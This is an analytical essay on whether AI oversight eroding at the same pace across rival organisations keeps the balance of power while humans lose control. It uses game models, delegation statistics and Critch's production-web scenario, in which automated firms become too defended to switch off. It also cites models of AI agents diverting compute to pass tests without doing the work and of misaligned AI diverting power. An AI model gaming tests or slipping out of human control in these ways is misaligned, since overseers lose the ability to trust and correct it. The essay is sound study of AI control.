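# Whether AI oversight that erodes everywhere at once preserves the balance of power while humans lose control

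## What a balance among AI-assisted organisations is, and two ways it can end

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no actor can impose its will on all the others. The idea comes from the study of states. The eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel called for an arrangement in which no state could "absolutely predominate and prescribe laws to the others", in the wording of an old Encyclopaedia Britannica article, *Balance of Power*. The actors need not be equal. According to the article, one large state and several small ones are in balance as long as some alliance of the small ones could check the large one. The definition also fits companies and other organisations that compete for power or resources, so "actor" here includes them too.

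Suppose every actor works with AI. A defence ministry has AI compare procurement plans, and the minister signs one or sends them all back. A shipping company has AI price its routes, and its managers choose which ones to run. This is augmentation, in which AI makes people more capable but people still make the decisions. Autonomous AI instead makes and carries out decisions without a person approving them. The starting world has several rivals, all augmented and still directed by people, and none is strong enough to dominate.

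That world can end in two ways. One actor may hand its decisions to autonomous AI and pull ahead of the rest. Or all of them may hand over decisions slowly and at about the same pace, so that nobody pulls ahead, but after some years people are no longer in charge anywhere.

### Why some people want such a balance

In his December 2025 essay "Balance of power", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for keeping power spread out. He starts from economies of scale. An actor with twice a rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, so its lead grows every year, and if nothing counteracts this, it ends up with nearly everything. Historically, two things did. Large organisations were inefficient because communication was difficult and their members quarrelled a lot. Know-how also spread, as employees changed jobs, competitors took products apart, and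 poorer countries caught up by trading with richer ones.

Buterin worries that technology has weakened both of these brakes. Automation lets a large organisation grow without adding as many people to coordinate. A company can also sell the use of a product but keep the ability to modify or copy it to itself. So Buterin wants societies to deliberately spread technology. Examples include the European Union's common charger rule, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and "copyleft" software licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code.

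One objection is that spreading powerful technology also spreads the means of doing great harm. Buterin proposes building and spreading defensive technology as well, to make a world of many capable actors safer. His disagreement with people who would prefer a few well-guarded developers depends partly on whether defence can keep up.

The case for diffusion is about how power is spread across actors. Diffusion benefits ordinary people because a customer whom one company treats badly can go to another, and a foolish policy in one country leaves the others free to do better. But those benefits depend on somebody inside each actor being able to act on what people want. Giving ten actors the same AI may well prevent a monopoly, but it doesn't determine how much of their decision-making they leave to the AI.

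### Oversight comes in degrees

Oversight means that people check AI decisions and have the knowledge, time and authority to change or stop them. It can weaken a great deal before it disappears.

A buyer at a supermarket chain might have an AI system that proposes 400 stock orders a day. At first she reads every order and approves or rejects it. The orders are nearly always fine, so after some months the system places them itself and she checks a random 20 a day. Later she stops looking at orders and reads a weekly summary that the system writes. Eventually she only sets goals, such as full shelves and little waste, and checks the system's work if the results disappoint her.

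Each step weakens her oversight in a different way. When she samples 20 orders out of 400, she has a 95% chance of missing a single disastrous order. If a fault spoils ten orders every day, she has about a 40% chance of seeing an example on the first day, and over 90% within a working week. Sampling therefore preserves most of her ability to detect recurring faults, but little of her ability to detect one-off errors. When she relies on summaries, what she knows depends on what the system includes. When she only sets goals, she learns of a problem only once it is large enough to show in the results. Neither she nor anyone above her ever decided to put the AI in charge of buying.

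More capable AI does not by itself force anyone to take these steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator drives the work and calls on the AI for help. The AI consults an approver only when it gets stuck or before it does something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues take one AI agent through all five levels without changing its model or tools, which shows that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, though whoever makes that choice may not give it much thought.

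This process can be seen in programming. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its users by default to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, and the company suspected that many were clicking by reflex. From August 2026, it made automated review of actions the default on several of its paid plans, on the grounds that the automated check had matched or beaten human review in its tests. Before the change, users had the authority to reject actions, but most were probably not using the time or knowledge that a real check requires. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they were paying attention to at least some decisions.

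That makes it harder to put a number on delegation, which means handing a decision or task to AI. The natural measure is the share of decisions handed over, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes close to measuring it. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or the AI. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Combining these into a single figure requires deciding how many execution decisions one planning decision is worth, and there is no obviously right answer.

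Less checking doesn't always mean less oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often when something looks unusual. A supermarket buyer who stops reading routine orders might likewise spend the time on unusual ones.

People ultimately care about human control, which is their ability to determine what an organisation does and to reverse course. Oversight is one means to it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist on asking who has control and at what level. In their example, a shepherd with a sheepdog commands no individual sheep but still controls the flock. The buyer who only sets goals could be in the shepherd's position.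 With the same organisation chart, she could also have lost control altogether, if nobody at the chain remembers how to order stock and switching the system off would empty the shelves.

### Defection and drift

Defection is one actor's identifiable switch from augmentation to autonomous AI while the others hold back. Suppose one of several rival states puts its military planning under autonomous AI and dissolves the staff who did it. Its rivals may find out late, but they can learn who switched, when, and what changed. A defection can therefore serve as a trigger, meaning an observable event or crossed threshold that leads others to respond. They might protest, impose sanctions, form an alliance or make the same switch themselves.

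Drift is a gradual fall in oversight through many small acts of delegation, like those of the supermarket buyer. It is symmetric when all actors drift at about the same pace. This can happen without an agreement, because an actor that sees its rivals save time by delegating has a reason to delegate too. Each act of delegation looks like ordinary management, so a rival's intelligence service might see nothing worth reporting if a company went from reading every order to reading every twentieth.

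Such a process could lead to what *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms but humans have lost control. The paper contrasts this with an "Augmented Economy", which builds up people's abilities so that they keep pace with AI. It expects markets to move towards the hollow version if firms can keep the gains from automation and leave the catastrophic risks to others. The best-known statement of the broader worry is the gradual disempowerment thesis in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which holds that people lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces them there.

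In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society over time, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Defection loosely resembles the decisive type and drift the accumulative type, but a defection need not destroy anyone, and drift need not end in a collapse; shops can stay stocked throughout. Kasirzadeh uses "triggering event" for the shock that sets off the collapse. Here, "trigger" means almost the opposite, a warning that reaches others while they can still act.

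Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas resistance and conflict changed the course of past technologies. If that is right, drift would itself provoke resistance and conflict that could act as triggers.

### Two claims about symmetric drift

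Two claims are under test in what follows.

1. If all actors drift together, no actor gains an edge over the others.
2. Symmetric drift reaches the same end as a defection, with people no longer in control, but without a trigger.

The two claims are compatible because they are about different things, though they can seem inconsistent. Claim 1 makes symmetric drift sound harmless, since everyone keeps the same relative position, while claim 2 makes it sound as bad as the outcome the balance was supposed to prevent.

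In a simple example, three actors, A, B and C, each have a third of total power, and people make 90% of the decisions in each. If that figure falls to 10% in all three and their relative strength doesn't change, each actor still has a third of the power and none can impose its will on the other two. The balance of power is the same as before, even though people now decide much less of what these organisations do.

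For a rough total, multiply each actor's share of power by the share of its decisions that people take, and add up the results:

H = p(A) × h(A) + p(B) × h(B) + p(C) × h(C)

Here p is an actor's share of power, h is the share of its decisions that people make, and H is the share of all power that people direct. The balance depends only on the three values of p. Symmetric drift lowers every h without changing any p. A defection by A lowers only A's h at first, but if autonomous AI is an advantage, the values of p then start to change too. The figures below for A's gains are invented for the comparison.

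| Situation | Power of A, B, C | Decisions people take in A, B, C | Power that people direct (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting world | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% |
| After symmetric drift | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% |
| A defects and pulls ahead | 60%, 20%, 20% | 10%, 90%, 90% | 42% |
| A defects and takes everything | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10%, none left, none left | 10% |

The second and fourth rows show in what sense drift and defection could reach "the same end". H is 10% in both, although power is evenly split in the second row and A has all of it in the fourth. Someone who watched only the distribution of power would see a disaster in the fourth row but nothing wrong in the second.

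H is a crude measure because it weights all of an actor's decisions equally. The coding data suggest that people keep making some kinds of decision much longer than others. If the 10% of decisions that people still make include which goals to pursue and whether to switch the AI off, people may have kept much more control than H suggests.

Three rivals can all lose control without anyone gaining it. This cannot happen with relative power, because the shares must add up to one. Chin and colleagues point out that control is not always zero-sum and that several entities can lose it at once, for instance when many companies depend on the same few AI providers and a fault at one provider affects all of its customers. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because events become too many or too fast for them to handle.

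So both claims can be true together. The example does not show that either is true, because it assumes that the thirds stay fixed and does not explain how anyone would notice the fall from 90% to 10%.

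## Why each actor loosens oversight when its rivals do

The usual explanation for a shared fall in oversight is competition. Actors that check their AI systems less move faster, and the rest must match them or fall behind. No actor has to want AI in charge for this to happen. How far this explanation holds depends on how much oversight reduces performance and how much of it actors would drop even without rivals.

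### The Production Web

The best-known story of this kind is in AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). ("Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors instead of one.) In the story, several technology companies sell software that helps managers by analysing a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommending more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them and even settle some quarrels. Companies in nearly every industry automate management jobs, sometimes up to the chief executive, and those that hold back begin to fall behind.

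The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, construction and utilities link up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group, called the production web, can run without outside supplies. One member adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to itself. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers and given them generous retirement packages.

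So far people are doing well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the transaction records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Lawsuits fail because competition law requires evidence of harm to consumers, and consumers are better off than ever. By the time people are sure that the companies pursue production at human expense, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to switch off. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

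In this scenario, oversight falls because a company that keeps its managers loses ground to one that doesn't. This happens early, and the explanation doesn't depend on the extinction at the end.

Critch then retells the story with the roles changed, and every version ends the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the production web, their economies boom, and stricter countries either relax theirs or stop mattering much.

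Critch calls what they share a "robust agent-agnostic process". Such a process is robust if it tends to get back on course after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, he catches up, and different people can lead at different times. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person. If oversight erodes through a process like this, closing or reforming a single company would change who takes the next step but not the outcome.

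In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course, because faster producers grow and slower ones shrink, whatever their reasons for being slow. The stories assume this pressure without measuring it. Critch also wrote them all to reach the same ending, so their agreement illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

In the discussion below the post, Critch gave a smaller example that is easier to examine. An automated chief executive meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings make the company sluggish, so the directors tell the system to act without them more often. It warns them that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Other boards do the same, and each board wishes the others would stop. (Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that a system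 which drifts away from its directors like this is simply misaligned, but the directors' motive for cancelling the meetings is the same either way.)

Nobody deceives these directors, and they aren't lazy. They know what they are giving up and have a reason to do it.

### A game with two actors

A small game with invented numbers can show when that reason is good enough. Two actors, A and B, each have a power of 1 while people oversee their AI. An actor that drops oversight has a power of 1.5. Each actor values every percentage point of its share of total power at 1, and losing control of its own organisation at −6.

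If both actors keep oversight, each has half the power and a payoff of 50. If only A drops it, A has 1.5 of the 2.5 units of power, or 60%. Subtracting 6 for dropping oversight leaves A with a payoff of 54, while B gets 40. If both drop it, each has 1.5 of 3 units, which is again half, and the same subtraction leaves each with 44.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 54 |
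| **A drops oversight** | A 54, B 40 | A 44, B 44 |

If B keeps oversight, A gets 54 by dropping it and 50 by keeping it. If B drops oversight, A gets 44 by dropping it and 40 by keeping it. Dropping oversight is therefore A's dominant choice, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both drop oversight and get 44 each, when they would have got 50 each by keeping it. Power is as evenly balanced as before, but each side has given up control of its own organisation.

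Dropping oversight raises an actor's power from 50 to 60 if its rival keeps oversight, and from 40 to 50 if its rival drops it too. An actor therefore does better to keep oversight if it counts losing control as a loss of more than 10 points. If the loss is 12, dropping oversight leaves it with 48 instead of 50, or 38 instead of 40, so both actors keep their people in charge. The result depends largely on how much the decision-makers mind losing control, and they may mind less than everyone else. A board might count the risk to its shareholders but not the risk to the public. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the deployer's "skin in the game", and distinguishes the amount of checking that deployers choose for themselves from the amount that a planner would choose for society.

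The size of the speed advantage matters just as much. If dropping oversight multiplies an actor's power by m, the actor gains 50 × (m − 1)/(m + 1) points against an equal rival. If the harm from dropping oversight is 6 points, the actor benefits only when m is above about 1.27. An actor that could become only 10% more powerful would gain 2.4 points, so it should keep its oversight.

Drift happens in small steps, though, so suppose that the actors give up oversight a tenth at a time. Each tenth adds 0.05 to an actor's power and takes 0.6 points off its payoff. The first step raises A's share of total power from 50% to 51.2%, a gain of about 1.2 points against a loss of 0.6. When B matches it, both are back at 50% and slightly worse off than before. By the last step B's power is already 1.5, and A gains only about 0.8 points by going from 1.45 to 1.5, but this is still more than the 0.6 it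 loses. Each step benefits the actor that takes it, but after both have taken all ten, their payoffs have fallen from 50 to 44 each.

Rivals can also loosen oversight in small steps when neither would drop it all at once. If losing control completely subtracts 11, neither actor would give up all its oversight in one step, because 60 − 11 is less than 50. But giving up a tenth of it subtracts 1.1 and initially gains 1.2. Both rivals would give up about three tenths of their oversight before the next step stopped being worthwhile.

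The example spreads the loss evenly over the steps, which is probably wrong. A supermarket buyer who stops reading half the routine orders is still in charge. The largest loss comes with the step after which nobody can take the work back. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for each of the first nine steps and 3.3 for the tenth, for the same total of 6. Both actors would take the first nine steps and refuse the last, which gains them only 0.8. A little oversight would then remain, provided that the actors recognise the last step when they reach it.

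### Helmets, layoffs and other versions of the dilemma

In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem among ice-hockey players. Most played without helmets, although they knew a helmet could save them from a serious injury. The only player to wear one would have been at a small disadvantage and might have looked timid. If all had worn helmets, nobody would have been at a disadvantage, and some players said they wouldn't mind a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

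Oversight is harder to restore than helmet use. Players can see who is wearing a helmet, but an outsider can hardly tell whether a company's managers read what they sign. A player can also put a helmet on tomorrow, while an organisation that has lost the people who understood its work may need years to replace them.

The AI case also looks better than the helmet case because the two actors' combined power rises from 2 to 3 when both drop oversight, whereas players gain nothing when they all go without helmets. The payoffs leave out this increase because they count only shares of power. If the extra power means cheaper food or better medicines, people might reasonably prefer the outcome with less control. The dilemma fits two rival defence ministries, which mostly care about relative strength, much better than it fits two supermarket chains.

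More rivals can make restraint harder. *The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* models firms that automate work and thereby shrink demand for what they all sell. Each firm keeps the whole saving from automating a task but bears only its share of the lost demand. If automating a task saves 3 and destroys demand worth 9, a firm with one rival loses 4.5 in sales by automating, so it holds back. With three rivals it loses only 2.25, so it automates, although the four firms together end up 6 worse off. Automating remains each firm's best move even if they all acknowledge that restraint would be more profitable for everyone. Critch's boards are in the same position when they all wish for a slowdown but don't slow down.

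The comparison is imperfect because an actor that loses control of its own AI suffers much of the harm itself, and in the oversight game it suffers all of it. The dilemma gets worse if one actor's failure also harms the others, for example if an unsupervised AI system causes an accident in a power grid they share.

The economist Pinter (2026) modelled such a spillover in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the real work. Diverting more capacity makes a loss that hits the whole economy more likely. But diversion also partly limits itself, because when AI does less useful work, firms want fewer workers to go with it, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable. The agents in the model care partly about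 profit, so they divert less than they otherwise would.

Firms can also pay to verify what their agents do. Pinter found that more verification by every firm does not always leave people better off, because wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns. But people can be better off if firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. In this model, competition doesn't cause a simple race to the bottom, but firms acting separately can still miss this improvement.

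The two-actor game also assumes identical actors. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma with the same order of payoffs, then extends it to a population of users with different priorities. Some mainly want output, some want reliable results, and some want to understand the work. One possible outcome is "delegation lock-in", in which even careful users stop verifying because being slow among a fast majority is too great a disadvantage. Another is a stable mixture in which a minority keeps verifying. Lock-in can also break down if undetected errors pile up until nobody can tell good products from bad ones.

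Since Hila assumes the types of user, the model shows what could happen, not how likely it is. It is still a useful correction to the idea that competition must force every actor to loosen oversight. In the two-actor game, an actor that kept its oversight strict while its rival loosened would get 40 instead of 44, and one that cared somewhat more about control than its rival did might accept the lower payoff.

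### Whether human review is a handicap

This argument assumes that dropping oversight makes an actor stronger. If human review improves an organisation's work, actors that keep it would have a competitive advantage.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this with a meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126. Each experiment had to measure how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In over 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is close to what oversight means in many offices.

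Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people working with AI did better on average than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone.

The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. A likely explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to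 overrule the AI.

If an actor's power in the game were proportional to its accuracy, removing people from the hotel-review task would raise its accuracy from 69 to 73 and take 1.4 points of share from a rival that kept them, far less than the cost of 6. Removing people from the bird task would lower its accuracy from 90 to 73 and lose it about 5 points. Accuracy losses as small as the one from keeping people in the hotel-review task are not enough to drive the race on their own.

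The split also suggests that the pressure to remove people may arrive at different times in different jobs. As long as people are better than AI at a job, a competitive organisation has a selfish reason to keep them involved. The incentive to remove them appears when AI overtakes them.

That evidence is old for the field, and most of the AI in it was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the work for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers and 1,955 effects. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 effects where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges around the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown,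 but it clearly remains.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)* reports that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Accuracy could therefore rise by at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, and only if someone always knew when to trust the person. Simply combining the two sets of judgments raised accuracy by 0.4 points. People still knew things that the AI didn't, but there was no good way to tell when to rely on them.

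Better-designed review can be more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and AI check the facts in AI-written text, then combined their ratings according to the AI's confidence. The combined ratings were more accurate than those from people or AI alone. Giving the human checkers an AI assistant helped further. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

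People may also need a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Where participants got this feedback, human–AI combinations seemed to do somewhat better. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. This compares different studies, so feedback may not be the cause. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the average shortfall is an inevitable result of involving humans.

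Approval by clicking also seems poor at stopping rare disasters, which a defender of oversight could call a better test of a human check than average accuracy. Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into each coding session in a test of 1,053 paid developers, and only 13.6% refused it. The company's automated check would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the test covered only routine prompts in the middle of a session, which are about the weakest form of review. Even so, a company that relied on this kind of approval would lose little safety by dropping it.

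Most of these measurements concern the quality of decisions, but Critch's boards cancel their meetings to avoid delay. If an actor's AI got 50% more done when it didn't have to wait for human approval, the actor could become 50% more powerful with no gain in accuracy. Laboratory tasks cannot show how large that effect is for a whole organisation, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates don't cover organisational performance. The effect surely varies between organisations. The factor of 1.5 is plausible for a trading firm, which may lose a deal in the minute it takes to consult someone, but much too high for a builder who waits four months for a permit and gains very little by approving the drawings a day sooner.

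### Drift that needs no rivals

Oversight can also fall for reasons other than competition. One way to tell whether competition is the cause is to ask whether oversight would still have fallen without rivals. The supermarket buyer stopped reading orders because they were nearly always fine, and she would probably have done the same at a chain with no competitors.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how oversight loosens. New users of its coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They did not jump when new models came out, so better AI can't be the whole explanation, and growing trust is probably part of it.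 Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Experienced users interrupted more often here too, in 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. But when Anthropic looked at individual actions that AI agents took for its business customers, it found that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex ones, where approving every step is least practical. Many of these users had deadlines and competitors, so the data don't rule out rivalry as a cause, but they fit a simpler explanation, that people check less because checking is tedious and the results have been good.

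Good results can also make people worse at checking, even without a competitor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects AI agents with the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. The paper also describes approval by reflex and developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Someone who never does the work may not acquire the expertise to judge it.

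Evolutionary models, in which strategies that earn more become more common, point in the same direction. *Disentangling trust from cooperation (2025)* defines trust as reduced monitoring of a partner, a shortcut that saves the effort of constant checking. Trusting strategies did well against strategies that never used trust, and even against one designed to build up trust and then exploit it. So a habit of checking less can spread because it saves effort, even where some partners abuse it. The paper likens the effort of monitoring a partner to that of auditing an AI system, but it models players in a social dilemma, not organisations.

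People are also attached to making their own decisions, which slows drift. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a group had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups that delegated their choices to artificial agents succeeded more often, partly because the agents could not change course on impulse. Yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves. In the evolutionary model of the same game, which did not include this preference, delegation prevailed in the long run.

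A right to intervene may weaken this reluctance. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants acting as competing firms delegated pricing to an algorithm more readily when they could override it. A manager might likewise hand over a task because she keeps a veto, then slowly lose the habit and skill of using it.

Unlike competition, these causes can lead an actor to drop oversight even when it has no rival. Suppose that not having to check saves an actor effort worth 2. By dropping oversight, it then gains 12 if it has a rival but only 2 if it doesn't, and it loses 6 in both cases. A monopolist that judged this loss correctly would keep its people in charge. But habit and trust also make the loss harder to see, and a monopolist that came to think of the 6 as 1 would drop oversight.

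An agreement among rivals could therefore remove the 10 points that each gains from moving first and still leave a tired reviewer approving everything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies such as deliberate pauses in the software, rotating people out of review work, and practice that preserves their skills. All of these take time, which an actor in a race is trying to save. Much of the damage from competition may come from organisations skipping the upkeep that oversight needs.

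The causes also differ in how likely they are to make actors loosen oversight at the same pace. Under competition, each actor watches the others and has a reason to match them. Organisations that loosen oversight for convenience could do so at very different speeds, unless they use the same tools. For instance, Anthropic's switch to automated review by default reached competing customers at the same time, without any of them having to react to a rival.

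## Whether equal drift keeps power balanced

In the two-actor game, rivals that both dropped oversight still had half the power each. This result was guaranteed because the game assumes that both gain equally from the same decision. Real states and companies differ in size, wealth and access to AI, so the claim that drift leaves their relative positions unchanged needs a better argument.

### The argument from symmetry

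The best argument that equal drift keeps power balanced starts from a theorem about copying. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor considers games in which players compete for shares of a fixed total. The rules treat all players alike, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proved that a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total if it knows how everyone else chooses their actions.

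With 100 players, k can be 100, and a coalition of 99 then faces one outsider. Each member chooses an action independently, in the same way as the outsider. Since the rules favour nobody and all 100 players behave alike, each can expect 1% of the total, and the coalition 99%. A clever strategy gives the outsider no advantage, because the other 99 use it too.

Paul Christiano (2019) applied this to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, which doesn't want what people want, controls the other 1%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence. This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one ("stealing" means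 copying). In the comments on the essay, Christiano said he meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he treated making it true as a research goal.

The same reasoning suggests that power stays balanced under drift. If one shipping company gets stronger by letting AI set its prices, its competitors can do the same, and none gains on the others. An actor with a fifth of all power should keep roughly a fifth as long as it can use the others' strategies, however strange the winning ones become.

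This argument is about who gains influence, not whether people still direct the organisations that have it. Even for influence, the theorem doesn't guarantee a lasting balance, because Taylor's result is about expected shares, which are averages over possible outcomes. If two equal rivals toss a fair coin for the whole world, each has an expected share of half, but one of them ends up with everything.

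The theorem's guarantee also covers only coalitions of at least half the players. Taylor shows why with a game in which everyone names a number and those who name the majority's number split the prize. Suppose A, B and C each name a number from 1 to 10, and A and B secretly agree on one at random. C matches them one time in ten and then gets a third of the prize, so its expected share is only about 3%. C is as strong as A or B, but it isn't guaranteed a third of the prize if they work together.

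### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail, and he considers AI alignment the most important. To copy an unaligned AI's strategy, people need AI that is about as capable and works for them. If their system is excellent at making money but they can't get it to hand the money over, copying the strategy gives them no influence.

Poor alignment upsets the balance between two rivals when one rival's AI is worse aligned than the other's. Suppose A and B both raise their power to 1.5 by dropping oversight, but A's AI diverts a tenth of this to its own purposes and B's diverts three tenths. A is left with 1.35 and B with 1.05, a split of 56 to 44. If both systems divert three tenths, the split stays at 50 to 50, but neither organisation controls the diverted power.

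Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in the discussion that an AI system which defers to its users will also respect their mistakes, such as failing to understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that people could give such a system a broad task, like making money while keeping them in control of the company. He also thought the essay should have included a failure very close to drift, in which people give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

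Human fragility is another of the eleven. People need food, air and safety, so wars and epidemics hurt them in ways that don't hurt AI. If two equal actors depend on people to different degrees, the same disaster can leave one more powerful than the other. For example, if A relies on people for 90% of its work and B for 10%, an epidemic that keeps a third of all workers at home reduces A's output by 30% and B's by about 3%, which changes a 50–50 split to 42 for A and 58 for B. An actor that is slow to hand work to AI is more vulnerable to such disasters until it catches up.

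Recklessness is harder to copy. Suppose either of two equal rivals could rush an untested military AI into service, with a 60% chance of winning everything and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. An actor that counts only its share of power expects 60 out of 100 from the gamble and 50 from waiting, so it gambles. If it also counted mutual destruction as −100, it would expect only 60 − 40 = 20 from the gamble and would wait. A cautious actor could copy the reckless strategy only by accepting a 40% chance of the disaster it most wants to avoid. The reckless actor may not have to gamble, because its cautious rival expects −40 if it does and would be better off making large concessions to prevent the gamble.

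Actors can also differ in their ability to coordinate. An alliance of six small states with 10% of all power each can check a large state with 40%, but if quarrels and delays reduce the alliance's strength by a third, it is only as strong as the large state. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could make such differences worse. A corporation can design its AI systems to share information and plans, while systems that serve many people with different goals may struggle to act together. Six governments with different interests would face a similar problem, though AI could also help them negotiate.

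In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, which leaves everyone worse off than necessary and so gives everyone a reason to agree to stop. The second is that some values might lose to others even without such waste. His extreme example is a "locust-like" actor that only wants to grow and consume. It would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, which would put it ahead of anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else. It would have no reason to agree to stop, because it likes burning galaxies.

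The less exotic handicaps Carlsmith describes include refusing to lie and having to protect frail human bodies. Keeping people in charge could be another. If one state's citizens insist on it and its rival's don't care, the two states have different options and their positions are no longer symmetric. The size of this handicap is disputed. A well-aligned AI might pursue power as hard as any other and leave people to decide what to do with it, and a very rich world could easily afford to support those people. But this assumes the AI is aligned well enough for people to rely on it without checking, and checking is what slows down a state that keeps people in charge.

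### Equal gains

The balance of power is likely to survive drift under four conditions. All actors must benefit about equally from delegation, delegate at about the same pace, and see enough of what the others are doing to keep up. A small lead must also not be enough for a decisive first strike.

The assumption that gains are equal is the easiest of these to doubt. Two parties, A and B, could start with equal power and delegate the same decisions on the same day. If autonomy then raises A's power to 1.5 and B's to 2, the split between them shifts from 50/50 to 43/57.

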